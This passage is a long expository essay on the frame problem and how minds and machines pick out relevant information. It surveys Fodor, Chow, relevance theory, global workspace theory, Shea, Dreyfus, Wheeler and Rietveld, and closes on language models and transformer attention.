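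Fodor asked how a computational mind could assess a whole belief system. Samuels, whose work Chow discusses at length, answered that it may often fail to, and that for all anyone knows it fails in just the cases where the classical theory would predict failure, when a judgment requires consulting too many beliefs. If so, human mistakes would be evidence for the computational theory.

Fodor's answer was that a limit on what the program considers has to fall somewhere, and that human fallibility doesn't determine where. Chow imagines a thinker that considers only the top three items on its grocery list, whatever the task. It would never run out of time, but it would be useless for most tasks. People miss things too, but they do far better than this. They find enough of what matters to get by ("witness our not all being dead", as Fodor put it in 2008), and this success needs explaining.

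In working programs, the programmer has already limited what the program considers. Fodor complained, and Chow agrees, that the programmer decides case by case which properties go into the database, without any principle for leaving the others out. The success of such a program shows that the programmer could tell what was relevant to the task, and that ability is what we wanted to understand. The suggestion that thinkers "satisfice", or stop as soon as a result is good enough, has the same problem, because somebody or something still has to set the standard for good enough and recognize when a result meets it.

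Fodor also had two weaker arguments that no heuristic, or rule of thumb, could determine what is relevant. One was that a thinker with several heuristics must decide which to use, then how to decide that, and so on without end. The other was that the sleeping-dog strategy needs a way of telling one kind of situation from another, which already requires a judgment of relevance. Chow replies to both that a few simple cues could trigger a heuristic without any deciding. The cues would sometimes trigger the wrong one, but heuristics are fallible anyway. Some heuristics might also be built into the way the mind works, so that a person just uses them, much as a pocket calculator adds without first choosing a method.

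This reply stops the endless deciding about what is relevant, but it doesn't explain why the heuristics work. If simple cues usually bring the right knowledge to mind, something must have matched those cues to that knowledge. It could have been a designer, evolution or learning. Fodor's arguments don't rule out any of these, and appealing to heuristics doesn't show which it was.

### Fast search

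If Fodor thought that only an encapsulated system could be fast enough, search engines are a counterexample, because they are fast and can draw on anything in their database. Samuels proposed that the mind might use broadly similar techniques, which often but not always find much of what is relevant.

Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Chow reply that the searcher still has to know what to look for, as with "banana" and "mandolin". In the beer example, a person with a well-indexed memory who looks up "beer" and "fridge" might recall that the friend went shopping on Friday, but the football score mentions neither beer nor fridges. To reach it, the search has to go from the fridge to the friend, then to his team, then to last night's game. The same index also leads from the friend to his job, his sister and his bad knee. If every belief has links to 20 others, three steps reach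 as many as 8,000 beliefs.

Eight thousand is far fewer than trillions, so the objection is right that access to everything doesn't require examining everything. But nearly all of the 8,000 are useless for the question about beer, and a search that followed only the promising links would need a way to tell which links those were. An index also reflects somebody's earlier decisions about what to file together. If the friend's habits after a win are filed under both football and beer, the search is short only because whoever built the index had already noticed the connection.

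### Fridgeons and grue

The 1987 essay contains another puzzle, which Fodor conflated with the others. In this puzzle, a particle is a "fridgeon" at a given moment if Fodor's fridge is switched on at that moment. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever the fridge is on, so Fodor changes a property of every particle when he switches the fridge off.

Fodor's fridgeon example threatens the common-sense law of inertia. Assuming that an action leaves a fact unchanged is justified by the claim that most actions leave most things unchanged. But if being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching off a fridge changes an astronomical number of things, and anyone can invent any number of similar properties. Whether most facts stay the same therefore depends on which properties we agree to count.

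Fridgeons cause no trouble for the technical frame problem. A programmer can cover every particle with one line:

$$\forall x\,\forall t\;\big[\text{Fridgeon}(x,t) \leftrightarrow \text{On}(\text{fridge},t)\big]$$

It is hard to say on what principle we leave such properties out. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this problem with a puzzle published by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1954. Goodman's invented word "grue" applies only to green things before a certain time and only to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue. We take this experience as evidence that emeralds will go on being green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, in which case the ones we examine later will be blue. Goodman showed that learning from experience works only with the right predicates, and Fodor showed that assuming things stay as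 they are also depends on having the right predicates.

A solution to the problem of choosing the right predicates could leave the relevance problem unsolved, and vice versa. R2D1 had no beliefs about fridgeons. It was thinking about ordinary things such as walls, wheels and wagons, but there were too many facts about them. A thinker with only three beliefs, all about emeralds, could search them easily but would still need a reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

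Fodor irritated some readers by putting all this under one heading. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called his version the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". In one essay, Fodor described the frame problem as knowing when to stop thinking, as keeping "kooky" facts like those about fridgeons out of consideration, and as the whole of reasoning that goes beyond strict proof. Sperber and Wilson thought critics were wrong to take a problem with so many definitions too seriously, but they accepted that Fodor's underlying concerns were worth addressing and offered their own theory of relevance to help with them.

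### Six problems under one name

To address the confusion, Samuels (2010) and later Chow treated the frame problem as a family of related problems. Chow lists six. His "AI Frame Problem" is the technical frame problem, and the last column of the table uses his definitions to identify which thinkers each problem affects.

| Chow's name | The problem | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frame Problem | How to state compactly what actions leave unchanged | Systems that reason from explicit logical descriptions |
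| Update Problem | Which beliefs to revise when something new comes in | Any thinker whose beliefs can go out of date |
| Generalized Relevance Problem | Which of all the things that could bear on a task do bear on it | Any thinker that can draw on everything it knows |
| Computational Relevance Problem | How to limit what gets considered, at a manageable cost | Any finite thinker that knows a great deal |
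| Epistemological Relevance Problem | How to consider mostly the right things | Any finite thinker that knows a great deal |
| Representational Relevance Problem | How to organize knowledge so that the right parts are available when needed | Any finite thinker that knows a great deal |

Of the problems on the list, only the technical one is specific to machines that reason in logic. Fodor's argument about simplicity, which isn't on the list, is similarly narrow because it applies only to symbols whose form never changes. The other five problems arise for anything that has a lot of knowledge, little time and a changing world to deal with. That includes brains, and it would include a machine that used no sentences internally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Samuels is among those who have given reasons to think that the frame problem also arises for neural networks. Showing that a system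 is not a classical computer therefore answers Fodor's argument about simplicity, but it doesn't explain how the system finds what is relevant.

Chow thinks people don't solve all of these problems. Heuristics can solve the computational one, as even the grocery list would. But he argues that nobody solves the epistemological one, because relevance is objective and often unknowable. On his account, one thing is objectively relevant to another if a difference in the first would have made a difference to the second. The number of hairs on Caesar's head when he died might conceivably be relevant in this sense to next year's economy, and no economist could find it out. The only way to be sure of missing nothing is to do what scientists do, slowly and at great expense, and people don't try to do that in daily life.

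Chow seems to change the standard partway through. He introduces the epistemological problem as that of considering *mostly* what is relevant, with reasonable success rather than perfection. He then argues that people don't solve it, because they can't be certain they have missed nothing. People meet the first standard many times a day, but nobody meets the second, so failing to meet it is not a serious fault in a person or a computer.

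His positive proposal, which doesn't depend on where we set that standard, is that people manage because their knowledge is already well organized, and that heuristics work only because of this. He compares it to looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase with hundreds of books. If the books are ordered by author, we go straight to Doyle. If they are ordered by genre, we notice *Pride and Prejudice*, move on, and slow down at *Murder on the Orient Express*. If they are in no order, no search method will help much. The grocery-list thinker and the sensible one may both look at very little, but the sensible one looks where the things it needs are likely to be.

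Even a well-ordered bookcase separates some books that are relevant to the same question. Someone who wants to know how good a detective Sherlock Holmes was may also need a biography of Doyle or a manual of police methods, which a librarian would not shelve together. People make connections like that fairly often. Chow suggests that human memory may be a network in which any idea can in principle activate any other, with some links stronger than others, but he calls this only a gesture toward a solution.

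## How limited minds might pick out what matters

If human memory is a network of stronger and weaker links, as Chow suggests, a thinker still has to follow the useful links and stop searching in time. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this. Each may explain how relevant facts come to mind, or it may depend on something else that has already picked them out.

### Effects and effort

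The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson set out relevance theory in 1986. On their account, information is relevant to people if it has a cognitive effect when they combine it with what they already believe. It might lead to a new conclusion, strengthen an old belief or give them a reason to drop one. According to Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, the theory's main tenet is that relevant information has the greatest effects for the least processing effort.

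Suppose Maria asks her neighbor for a lift to the station and he replies, "My car is at the garage." He hasn't literally answered her question, but she can infer that he won't give her a lift, because garages repair cars and nobody can drive a car that is under repair. His reply is more relevant to her than "Something of mine has broken", which would have told her less. It is also more relevant than "It isn't true that my car isn't at the garage", which would have told her the same thing but taken more work to understand.

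According to the theory, Maria tries interpretations and inferences in the order in which they come to mind, easiest first, and stops when she has learned as much from the reply as she expected to. She could go on to wonder what the repair will cost or whether the garage opens on Sundays, but she already has her answer. This is a reply to Fodor's question about when to stop thinking, and the method takes little effort because Maria doesn't have to check her conclusion against everything else she knows.

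It works so well here partly because the neighbor has already picked out the one fact about his day that settles her question. Relevance theory relies on this kind of selection, since it holds that speakers imply, just by speaking, that what they say is worth the listener's effort. Nobody has made such a selection for the person wondering whether there is beer in a friend's fridge. If the friend's job and bad knee come to mind most easily, that person may well stop before getting to the football score.

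Chiappe and Kukla, in *Context selection and the frame problem*, objected that relevance theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it. In their 1996 reply, Sperber and Wilson agreed, but still thought the theory could help with Fodor's underlying concerns. They also asked how a mind can have better than arbitrary expectations of relevance if it can't know in advance what will prove relevant.

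*A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance*, a post on Cognition and Culture's research blog, presents the difficulty as a question of how a mind can tell which of two inferences will have the greater effects without making both.

One answer is to estimate the effects. Oaksford and Chater argue that information gain explains relevance. The expected gain from asking a question $q$ about some matter $X$ is the uncertainty $H$ beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains after each possible answer $a$:

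$$G(q) = H(X) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(X \mid a)$$

Suppose the friend's team was equally likely to win or lose, and that the chance of beer in the fridge is 10% after a win and 90% after a loss. Before we know the score, the chance of beer is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Learning either result would reduce that to about 0.47 bits, an expected gain of about 0.53 bits. We can calculate this gain without knowing the score, but only once we have thought of the score and connected it with beer.

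The blog post instead discusses the computer scientist John Holland's classifier systems, which consist of many competing if-then rules. Rules that have led to good results become stronger, so the system can favor a promising rule without working out what it would achieve this time. This gives the system a way to form expectations of relevance. But it relies on past learning to bring the right things to mind, and it helps less with a connection that the thinker has never made before.

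### Competition and broadcast

Maria follows a single train of thought, and finding the information she needs is part of it. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, thought this picture made the frame problem look hopeless. They called the design of Dennett's robots, which examine implications one at a time, absurd. They also denied that a large store of beliefs must be slow to search. In a suitably ordered data structure, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so about 40 comparisons are enough to search a trillion. They admitted that brains don't use such structures, and proposed a different way of getting relevant information to the reasoning process.

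One proposal uses global workspace theory, which Baars had developed as a theory of consciousness. Many specialist processes run in parallel, each handling, for example, an aspect of perception, planning or language. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and the system broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. The specialists respond, and the competition begins again. From outside, thoughts appear one after another, but each results from many computations running at once.

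Shanahan and Baars give the example of seeing an elephant in an inkblot. A serial thinker would have to check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a global workspace, a process that detects elephant shapes runs all the time, and an elephant-shaped blot activates it.

In a 2001 brain-imaging experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, words that people didn't consciously see activated only visual word areas. When people consciously saw the same words, parietal and prefrontal areas were also activated. This fits the theory that conscious information spreads widely through the brain, but it doesn't show whether the information that spreads is the information the person needs.

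That depends on how a process wins access. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could assign a value to its own relevance, with access going to the process with the highest value. This is fairly easy for the elephant detector, because it can measure how well the blot matches a shape. It is harder for a process that stores football results when the question is about beer. Successive broadcasts could help, as the question brings up the friend, then his team, then last night's score. But at each round the useful association has to get a higher value than the friend's job, his sister and his knee, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

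Analogy raises the same difficulty, since useful comparisons can come from anywhere. MAC/FAC, a program that Shanahan and Baars discuss, retrieves analogies in two stages. A crude filter that needs little computation reduces the stored items to a few candidates, and a more careful process then compares their structure with the problem's. Parallel processing can make the filter fast, but the program misses any good analogy that the filter rejects.

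Emotions might set some of the values. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotions quickly and effortlessly focus attention on what is relevant. Fear of the bomb might have saved R1 by making it consider the bomb while it planned to move the wagon. It is less clear what emotion would connect a football score with a fridge.

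### Concepts as a link between reasoning and specialized systems

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) also relies on specialized systems, but adds a way for people to draw on them when reasoning deliberately. Shea illustrates the relevance problem with someone deciding what to have for breakfast, who may need to think about deforestation in Borneo because the margarine might contain unsustainable palm oil.

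On this account, concepts are parts of thoughts, which we can combine freely and reason with in the same general way whatever the subject. They are also labels that give access to special-purpose systems, such as those for imagining movements, finding routes or judging how people will react. Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, gives the example of wondering whether you can get a stuffed chair home from the store. Your concepts of the chair and the car set off a simulation of putting the chair in the car. In the simulation the chair doesn't fit, so you decide to borrow a friend's minivan, without needing a stored belief about whether that chair fits in that car.

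Much of the work in the special-purpose systems sidesteps the frame problem because it requires no search. Shea models these systems on neural networks. Training builds assumptions about what is relevant into a network's dispositions to respond, so the network produces an output for a new input without looking anything up.

Dispositions can also depend on context. The right response to "Fire!" in a theater depends on whether the house manager or an actor shouts it, and a network can learn the difference by treating the surroundings as further input. Shea argues that this approach works far better than Fodor expected, but that it eventually reaches a limit.

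### The if-then problem

A person might notice one evening that a tree has come into fruit. Whether they should turn left or right on leaving their shelter the next morning depends on that tree. If they rely only on dispositions, the sight of the fruit has to affect the choice as the first input in a long chain, $I_1, I_2, \ldots, I_n$, where $I_n$ is the sight of the fork in the path. The disposition has the form "if $I_1$, and then $I_2$, and so on up to $I_n$, turn left". A chain that begins with the sight of a bare tree needs a different response.

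Shea calls this the if-then problem. A system that handles context in this way has to devote processing resources to each long chain of input it might encounter, and it eventually meets what Gallistel and King, who pressed the objection against neural networks, call the "infinitude of the possible". Even if each observation has only two possible values, 20 observations make

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

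different chains, and each further observation doubles the number.

The figure exaggerates the difficulty for a network that generalizes well, because such a network can treat most of those chains alike. But it must first have learned which differences to ignore, and a difference that never mattered in training may matter in a new situation. Shea thinks language models face the problem too, even though they accept long inputs.

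The remedy is to store an explicit memory that the tree is in fruit. The person can then reason from it the next morning or the next week, without having a disposition for everything that happened in between. Explicit reasoning also works in situations far outside anyone's experience. Einstein, for example, could imagine chasing a beam of light and work out what he would see.

However, the person now has to find the right memory, so the frame problem returns. Shea points out that AI systems with explicit memories often deal with it by searching the whole store. In a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, each character in a small artificial world has a record of every event it has experienced. The program retrieves a few events according to how recent, important and relevant they are, but it measures relevance by comparing the present situation with every event on record.

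### Using dispositions to search memory

A thinker could instead look up only what they have filed under the concepts in the question. For a question about breakfast, that might mean everything about cereal, toast and fruit. Shea objects that this is still an enormous amount to check, and that it would miss the palm oil unless the search also covered other files, such as the one for margarine.

Shea himself proposes that minds use the dispositions of special-purpose systems to retrieve information for reasoning. Some of these dispositions connect thoughts directly. Someone who thinks that Moby is a whale may go straight to thinking that Moby is a mammal, without retrieving the premise that all whales are mammals or anything else about whales.

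Other dispositions depend on similarity. Shea describes systems that represent things as points in a space, with similar things close together. Someone deciding how to treat one person can move to the nearby representation of a similar person and recall what they did then. The context can determine which kind of similarity counts. If $x$ and $y$ are two points and $u$ is a direction of length one in the space, the distance between them along that direction is

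$$d_u(x, y) = |(x - y) \cdot u|$$

Suppose a tiger has invented scores of 6 for size and 9 for danger, and a dolphin has 6 for size and 2 for danger. Their size scores are the same, but their danger scores are 7 apart. A question about transporting animals could therefore bring them to mind together, while a question about swimming with them would not.

Shea cites evidence that brains organize meanings somewhat like this. Huth and colleagues (2016) recorded brain activity while people listened to hours of radio stories, and could predict activity in many areas from numerical descriptions of the words. One dimension ran from perceptual and physical categories to social and emotional ones. Grand and colleagues (2022) found that distances in a trained network predicted people's judgments that tigers and dolphins are alike in size but not in danger. These findings are more direct evidence that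 such spaces exist than that people use them to find relevant memories.

A thinker can also consult several systems about the same scene. Shea imagines a great-aunt arriving at a family gathering. The thinker's sense of how people and objects move suggests that she will head for the gap on the sofa, and their sense of the family's social hierarchy suggests that this will be a disaster, because she will be rude to the relative next to her. Each system contributes only one or two considerations, which the thinker can combine by reasoning. No single system searches everything, but Shea argues that many systems, each consulted in several ways, can approximate a search that draws relevant information from anywhere. This part of the account aims to solve the problem, though only partially.

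Shea also offers a reply to Fodor's worry about computations that depend on a whole system of beliefs. He compares such a computation to a comet's path. Every body in the solar system affects the comet, but their effects are combined in the gravitational field at its location. In a trained network, the shape of the space likewise reflects many past experiences at once, and a single move through it takes little computation.

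The comparison does not explain how the space got its shape. Shea considers the objection that this merely pushes the problem back, and answers that people learn these spaces laboriously from experience. How they do so, Shea argues, is a separate question from the frame problem. That is fair if we are asking how a thinker finds relevant information now. But the account then explains a present sense of relevance by past learning, as Holland's rules do, and works best where the past is a good guide.

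### Whether similarity is enough

Machery (2026), in a review of Shea's *Concepts at the Interface*, thinks Shea may be on the right track but objects that similarity differs from relevance. Changing which similarities count helps only if the thinker changes them in a relevant way, and working out which changes are relevant may be the frame problem again.

Shea has an answer for some questions. The concepts in a thought can constrain one another, so the idea of swimming with an animal could select the dimension of danger. The breakfast example is harder. Shea suggests that a person might arrange consumer goods by environmental impact, which would separate margarine from a sliced apple and bring Borneo to mind. But nothing in the question of what to have for breakfast mentions the environment. Someone who often thinks about the environment may be disposed to compare foods that way, while someone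 else may never think of palm oil. This is a believable description of people, but it explains how they find the relevant fact by appealing to a habit of looking for facts of that kind.

Machery also sees a tension in the idea that a concept is a label for particular bodies of information. Thinking about cats can make someone think about poetry. If the concept of a cat gives access to only some systems, it can't lead to everything that might be relevant, but if it gives access to all of them, it is hardly a label for anything in particular. Shea could accept the limit, since the account is meant to provide only an approximation, and a thinker can move from one concept to another. The number of steps would then matter, as it did for the football score.

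Machery's remaining objection is that reasoning itself is isotropic, and that describing how simulations supply information doesn't explain this. The objection is strongest when a conclusion depends on weighing a lot of evidence. Shea's own example is the conclusion that human activity has caused most of the warming since industrialization, which rests on many kinds of data, models and arguments. A simulation might remind a scientist of a neglected piece of evidence, but the scientist still has to judge how well the whole body of evidence supports the conclusion.

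In an online symposium on the book, Margolis pointed out that people often talk themselves through a problem, and suggested that inner speech and simulation might prompt each other in a cycle. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agreed that a fuller account would have to say more about language, and called the cycle a nice hypothesis about what it is to think in language. Such a cycle would give a thinker many more memory cues, but something would also have to steer it toward useful ones. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, asked whether language models have concepts in Shea's sense, given that they lack many of the systems people use for simulation. Shea replied that current chatbots don't combine reasoning and simulation as people do, and that this combination lets people partly avoid and partly solve the frame problem.

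Shea doesn't claim that people solve the relevance problem completely. To make up for what they overlook, people use deliberate tricks, such as moving to a different place, looking up a random word or asking who, what, where, when and why. Some advice is much more specific, such as reminding climbers planning a remote expedition to check what kind of cooking fuel will be available. That people invent and share such advice suggests to Shea that recalling what is relevant is a practical problem for human minds too.

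## Dreyfus's regress and the claim that skilled agents never face the problem

Shea, like Fodor, assumes that a thinker has to find the relevant facts among everything it knows. Dreyfus thought the problem began with this assumption. He argued that a machine that has to pick out what is relevant will never finish, and that skilled people rarely have to do this. His view of people drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from careful description of experience.

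### The regress of contexts

When the tea-cup robot takes out a cup, the facts that matter depend on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. Even with a rule for each job, the robot needs to identify which job it is doing. If nobody has told it, it has to infer this from the state of the kitchen.

Suppose a robot detects a steaming kettle. This suggests someone is making tea, unless the hot water is for scrubbing the shelves. The kettle's meaning depends on a wider context, such as whether the household is expecting guests or moving out. Boxes in the hall suggest moving out, unless they contain cakes for the guests. To interpret the boxes, the robot needs a still wider context, which it must also recognize from features whose meaning depends on context.

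Dreyfus's example was a program looking for a face in a picture. To treat two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must have separated the hair and outline from the shadows. That requires some reason to expect faces, such as the picture showing a home, but the program must also recognize the home from its features. Dreyfus concluded that this leaves the programmer with "a regress of contexts".

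Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces the regress to the data such programs start with. The brightness of a point in an image, for example, has no significance of its own, so the program has to add some. If it does so with a stored rule, it needs another rule to determine when the first applies, and that rule has the same problem.

A programmer can stop the regress by telling the robot that it is making tea. This works wherever somebody can list the possible contexts beforehand, as in chess. The regress also depends on the robot recognizing contexts by rules that need interpreting. Chow's reply to Fodor, that simple cues could trigger a heuristic without any decision, applies here too, because such a cue doesn't have to be interpreted in a wider context. Dreyfus's argument therefore shows that recognition must at some point rely on something other than such rules, but it doesn't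 show what.

### Skilled coping

Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem through skill. Heidegger had observed that we hear a motorcycle directly, rather than hearing a bare noise and working out what it is. Hearing only noise takes an artificial frame of mind. In the same way, someone making tea sees the cup as something to pour into. Dreyfus described a skilled person as entering a situation with "a readiness to deal with what normally shows up". On his account, the person already sees that the situation calls for some actions and not others, so they never have to pick out the relevant facts from a heap of neutral ones.

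Merleau-Ponty's work suggested how people come to be like this. Someone who has learned their way around a city doesn't need to consult a stored map, because the city looks different to them and the right turning stands out. If a response works badly, they learn to distinguish situations that used to look alike, and each then prompts a more exact response.

Dreyfus also thought that no stored description of a context could serve the same purpose, because the significance of each thing leads to that of many others. Wheeler's computer is for writing a paper, which is part of being an academic. It is also for playing games, which leads to negotiations with a son about how long he may play, and then to what makes a good parent.

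Skilled people sometimes have to stop and think, for example when a tire goes flat. But even then, as Wheeler points out, the driver encounters the tire as the thing that has interrupted the journey, rather than as a lump of rubber with a certain mass whose relevance must then be worked out.

All this describes well what skilled activity is like, but it is weaker evidence about what produces it. On Dennett's account, the man making a midnight snack uses facts that never cross his mind, and people might likewise select what is relevant without being aware of it. Wheeler, who is sympathetic to Dreyfus, still calls Dreyfus's solution "radically incomplete" without an account of a physical mechanism that could work this way.

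### Staying in a context and switching to another

Dreyfus thought that Brooks's robots, which stored no description of their surroundings, avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they couldn't respond to changes in what a feature meant. A robot of this kind that cleared away cups would take one from the draining board and one that a guest was about to drink from. It wouldn't have to work out what a cup means in each case, because its designer would have given every cup the same meaning.

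Wheeler thinks such machines explain more than Dreyfus allowed. He distinguishes the problem of acting appropriately within a context from the problem of switching between contexts when there is no limit on what new ones may come up. To address the first, he uses Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more, so she can reach him by turning toward that side. Two nerve cells between her ears and her legs respond properly only to the rhythm of that song. Other sounds therefore don't steer her, and she doesn't have to identify each sound and then decide whether it is relevant.

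Wheeler also disagrees with Dreyfus about representations, meaning internal states that stand for things in the world. Dreyfus wanted to explain relevance without them. Wheeler describes a robot, built by Franceschini and colleagues, that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. After each movement it makes a temporary map that records obstacles only as directions to avoid. The robot represents obstacles without any regress, because it doesn't use the map to work out what context it is in. This suggests that the regress comes from trying to represent the context rather than from representation itself.

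A collection of such mechanisms would still fail when a new kind of situation arose. To explain how an agent switches between kinds of situation, Wheeler proposes systems in which each part continually affects many others and is affected by them, an arrangement he calls continuous reciprocal causation. One example is the GasNet, a small simulated neural network whose neurons signal along connections and can also release a simulated gas. The gas spreads and changes how the neurons it reaches respond, so the network can reorganize itself as it runs. GasNets have controlled robots in simple tasks, such as finding a target, but Wheeler admits that the evidence for open-ended switching is far from decisive.

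Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, which was based partly on studies of smell in rabbits. The model uses attractors, which are patterns of activity that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, much as balls released on different slopes roll into the same valley. Past experience shapes a landscape of attractors, which collapses and forms again with each sniff. When an animal learns a new smell, its brain's patterns for all the other smells shift a little. Freeman's attractors were meant to provide what Brooks's robots lacked, because what a stimulus means to the animal can change with everything else it has learned. Dreyfus also suggested that other attractors influence the current activity, which might be how we sense that another situation is about to become relevant.

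Wheeler later raised a dilemma for this suggestion. If a shift of attention causes the new landscape, we still need to know why attention shifted to the right thing. If the landscape causes the shift, we need to know why the system settled into the relevant valley. He conceded that his own proposal has the same gap, since a machine that can reorganize itself flexibly may do so in irrelevant ways.

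Rietveld, in *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, rejects the division into two problems. If the female cricket is starving, or a predator is approaching, following the song is the wrong thing to do, however well she does it. Some patients with frontal lobe damage similarly use objects correctly but for no good reason, even after being told not to. One patient may start to undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house, and another may eat the examiner's apple, and they don't seem troubled by this.

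Wheeler could reply that the context includes whose bed it is. Rietveld asks whether it then also includes how tired the patient is and whether the house is on fire. If it does, the context has become the whole situation, and nothing remains of the narrower problem.

In Rietveld's account, a person is responsive to many possible actions at once. While someone types, their body may already be getting ready to reach for the coffee and cookies beside the keyboard. They switch tasks when one of these prepared responses takes over. The person's needs and interests affect which responses are ready. Freeman's work suggests part of a mechanism, since brain activity connected with what an animal is seeking can tune its senses to a particular smell before the smell arrives.

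The evidence from these patients supports the claim that competence with objects isn't enough for relevance. But it also gives Wheeler some support, because if damage can remove one ability and spare the other, there may well be two mechanisms. Rietveld's account fits coffee beside a keyboard better than last night's football score, which isn't in front of the person wondering about beer and has no obvious pull on them. Dreyfus thought that in such cases our familiarity with the world lets us step back and figure out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he doesn't explain how.

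### The claim that relevance cannot be computed

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, their name for the process by which a living thing picks out what matters to it. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, a co-author, had earlier helped to develop an account of the process as a continual trade-off between opposing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. They class that account as still computational and object that it takes the agent's goals for granted. Someone could therefore accept the earlier account without accepting that no algorithm can fully capture the process.

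Jaeger and colleagues begin by distinguishing small worlds, in which somebody has already defined the problems and the possible moves, from the large world that organisms live in. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant in the large world, and relevant things share no property that a program could test for. If a program treats the choice of what to consider as a search problem, it first has to decide where to search, which is another problem of the same kind. They add, as Fodor did, that choosing a suitable heuristic already requires a judgment of relevance. Since organisms do identify what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't do it by computation alone.

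They think organisms can tell what is relevant because something is at stake for them. A cell dies unless it keeps making its own parts and maintaining its boundary. This gives it a goal that nobody assigned to it, and things around it matter because they help or hinder that goal. What matters also depends on the body. Water is like syrup to a microscopic paramecium, which has to drill its way through, while a porpoise hardly notices the stickiness and needs a streamlined shape. They argue that no fixed formal description can capture how an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another.

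Having something at stake may explain why a fact is relevant to an organism, but not how the organism finds it. Dennett's R1 could have had a real fear of destruction and still overlooked what would happen to the bomb. The frontal patients are living organisms with plenty at stake, and they still respond to the wrong things. Saying that a healthy person "realizes relevance" may therefore only rename the ability to find relevant facts.

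The step from "no explicit rules" to "no computation" is also doubtful. GasNets run on ordinary computers, which update each simulated neuron by exact rules. None of those rules is about relevance or context, yet the network as a whole can respond flexibly to its surroundings. A system can thus be computational at one level without containing any rules for recognizing contexts. Similarly, even if nobody can list everything relevant in advance, an algorithm may still be able to respond to it, because the algorithm needn't contain such a list. Organisms don't have one either, and they overlook many relevant things.

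Jaeger and colleagues accept that a computer can simulate relevance realization to some extent, but they deny that the simulation would be the real thing. The dispute is over whether finding what is relevant is more like a storm, which gets nobody wet when simulated, or a calculation, which gives real answers even when simulated. The impossibility of a complete formal theory of relevance doesn't settle this. A simulation that reliably warned that the turkey is poisoned would be good enough for someone who only wants the warning.

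### Predictions about a system trained on text

The regress of contexts predicts that a program will fail if it recognizes contexts by explicit rules. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, so the regress alone predicts little about it. Dreyfus's account of skill predicts more, because a language model has no body and has never poured tea or found its way around a city. Its training text contains only what people have written about doing these things. We should therefore expect the model to do well where writers have spelled out what matters, and worse where people know what to do but rarely put it into words.

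On Wheeler's account, having internal representations doesn't count against a model. But he contrasts GasNets with networks in which activity passes forward in an orderly way, as it does through a language model's layers for each token. On his view, such a model might be competent within familiar contexts and less reliable at switching between new ones. The contrast is only partial, because each token a model produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a kind of loop.

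Extending Rietveld's account gives the most specific prediction, which is that a model with no concerns of its own might make the same kind of mistake as the frontal patients. Its response would be correct for the objects in a request but wrong for the situation as a whole. Researchers can test this by adding a fact that changes which action is right.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) applies the strong thesis directly to language models. Jaeger argues that their goals always come from outside and that they can't switch frames because they have only one frame, made up of their program and data. On this view, algorithms may beat people at particular tasks, but they can't deal with ambiguous situations or use common-sense knowledge.

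As a prediction of behavior, this has held up poorly, since language models now routinely interpret ambiguous requests and use a great deal of common sense. A model with one fixed program can also treat a cup differently in a request about tea than in one about cleaning. Jaeger could call all such successes mimicry, but then the thesis would only be about how to describe a model's behavior and would no longer predict it.

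In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid asked whether newer AI had refuted Dreyfus, looking mainly at systems that combine machine learning with explicitly stored knowledge. They concluded that AI had come closer to refuting him on common sense but had not done so, because the systems still lacked understanding. Their examples of apparent common sense include an assistant that uses a person's location to answer a question about traffic and one that looks up schedules and prices when asked to book a flight. These are poor tests of Dreyfus's claim, because a designer can know in advance that location matters to a question about traffic, just as the designers of Brooks's robots could decide which features their machines should respond to. Dreyfus's challenge concerned cases where a familiar feature takes on a meaning that no designer had provided for.

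## The case that language models sidestep the problem

The designers of Brooks's robots decided which features of a room the machines would respond to, but nobody makes that choice for a language model. Its developers choose the network design, the training text and the rewards, and training determines the rest. Some people conclude that the relevance problem never arises for a language model, because it has no list of beliefs to search. Whether they are right depends on what the model does instead.

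### How attention works

Most of today's language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. At the start, the vector for a word is the same wherever the word occurs. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, the philosopher Grindrod (2026) describes attention as the step that replaces each vector with one that also depends on the surrounding words.

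To do this, the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key produces a score for how strongly the second token should influence the first. The value is the information that the second token passes on. For all the tokens at once, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

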